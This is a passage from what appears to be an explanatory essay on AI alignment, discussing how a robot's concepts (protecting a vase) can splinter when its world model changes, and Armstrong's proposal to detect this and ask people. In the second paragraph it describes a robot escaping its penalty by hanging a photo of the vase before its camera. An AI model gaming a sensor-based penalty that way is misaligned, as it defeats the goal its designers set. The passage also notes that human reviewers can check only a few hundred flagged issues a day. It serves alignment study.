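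Rough definitions, like the one for the Shanghai closing numbers, can also still work after some revisions to the AI's model, because a shift in what a variable means affects both of the AI's forecasts in the same way. If "the vase is intact" came to mean "there is glass in the room", the shift wouldn't create a false difference between the two worlds, but it would hide a real one, because smashing the vase leaves the glass in the room.

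An agent's sensors can stay the same when its theory of physics changes, so designers could define the penalty in terms of sensor readings. De Blanc considers defining goals this way but rejects it because designers care about the world, and sensor signals are only a proxy for it. A robot penalized when its camera stops showing a vase could avoid the penalty by hanging a photograph of the vase in front of the camera.

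**Checking for splintering.** Armstrong suggests that an AI should look for places where the natural extensions of its old concepts disagree, and either become more cautious there or ask people what they want. In the vase example, a cautious robot would use whichever rule gives the higher penalty. Re-forming the vase would then be worth 0.84, and the robot would take the detour.

Armstrong adds that the AI should compare each new model with the one it had in training, not just with the previous one. Suppose every vase in the training rooms is blue and nothing else is, and that the robot's first model records only colour. The robot keeps protecting blue things after it moves to ordinary houses, and still does so after it learns to recognise shapes. Neither step looks like a crisis, but if the robot had compared its final model directly with its training, it would have noticed that "protect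 blue things" and "protect vases" fit the training equally well.

The check needs a way to tell which extensions are natural. Without one, there is always a grue-like rule that disagrees with the others, such as a rule that protects every vase except the one in front of the robot. Armstrong's definition requires simple extensions, but grue raises the same difficulty for simplicity.

Asking people is also limited by how much they can check. Yudkowsky imagined ten people who can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a daily total of 440. If the AI notices a catastrophic effect but ranks it 1,000th on its list of possible problems, nobody will look at it before the AI acts.

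Sometimes the people being asked have no answer yet. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences they haven't settled yet. The owner may know at once that she wouldn't accept a re-formed vase. But if she has never thought about it, her answer may depend on how the robot asks, so the robot needs some other way to decide.
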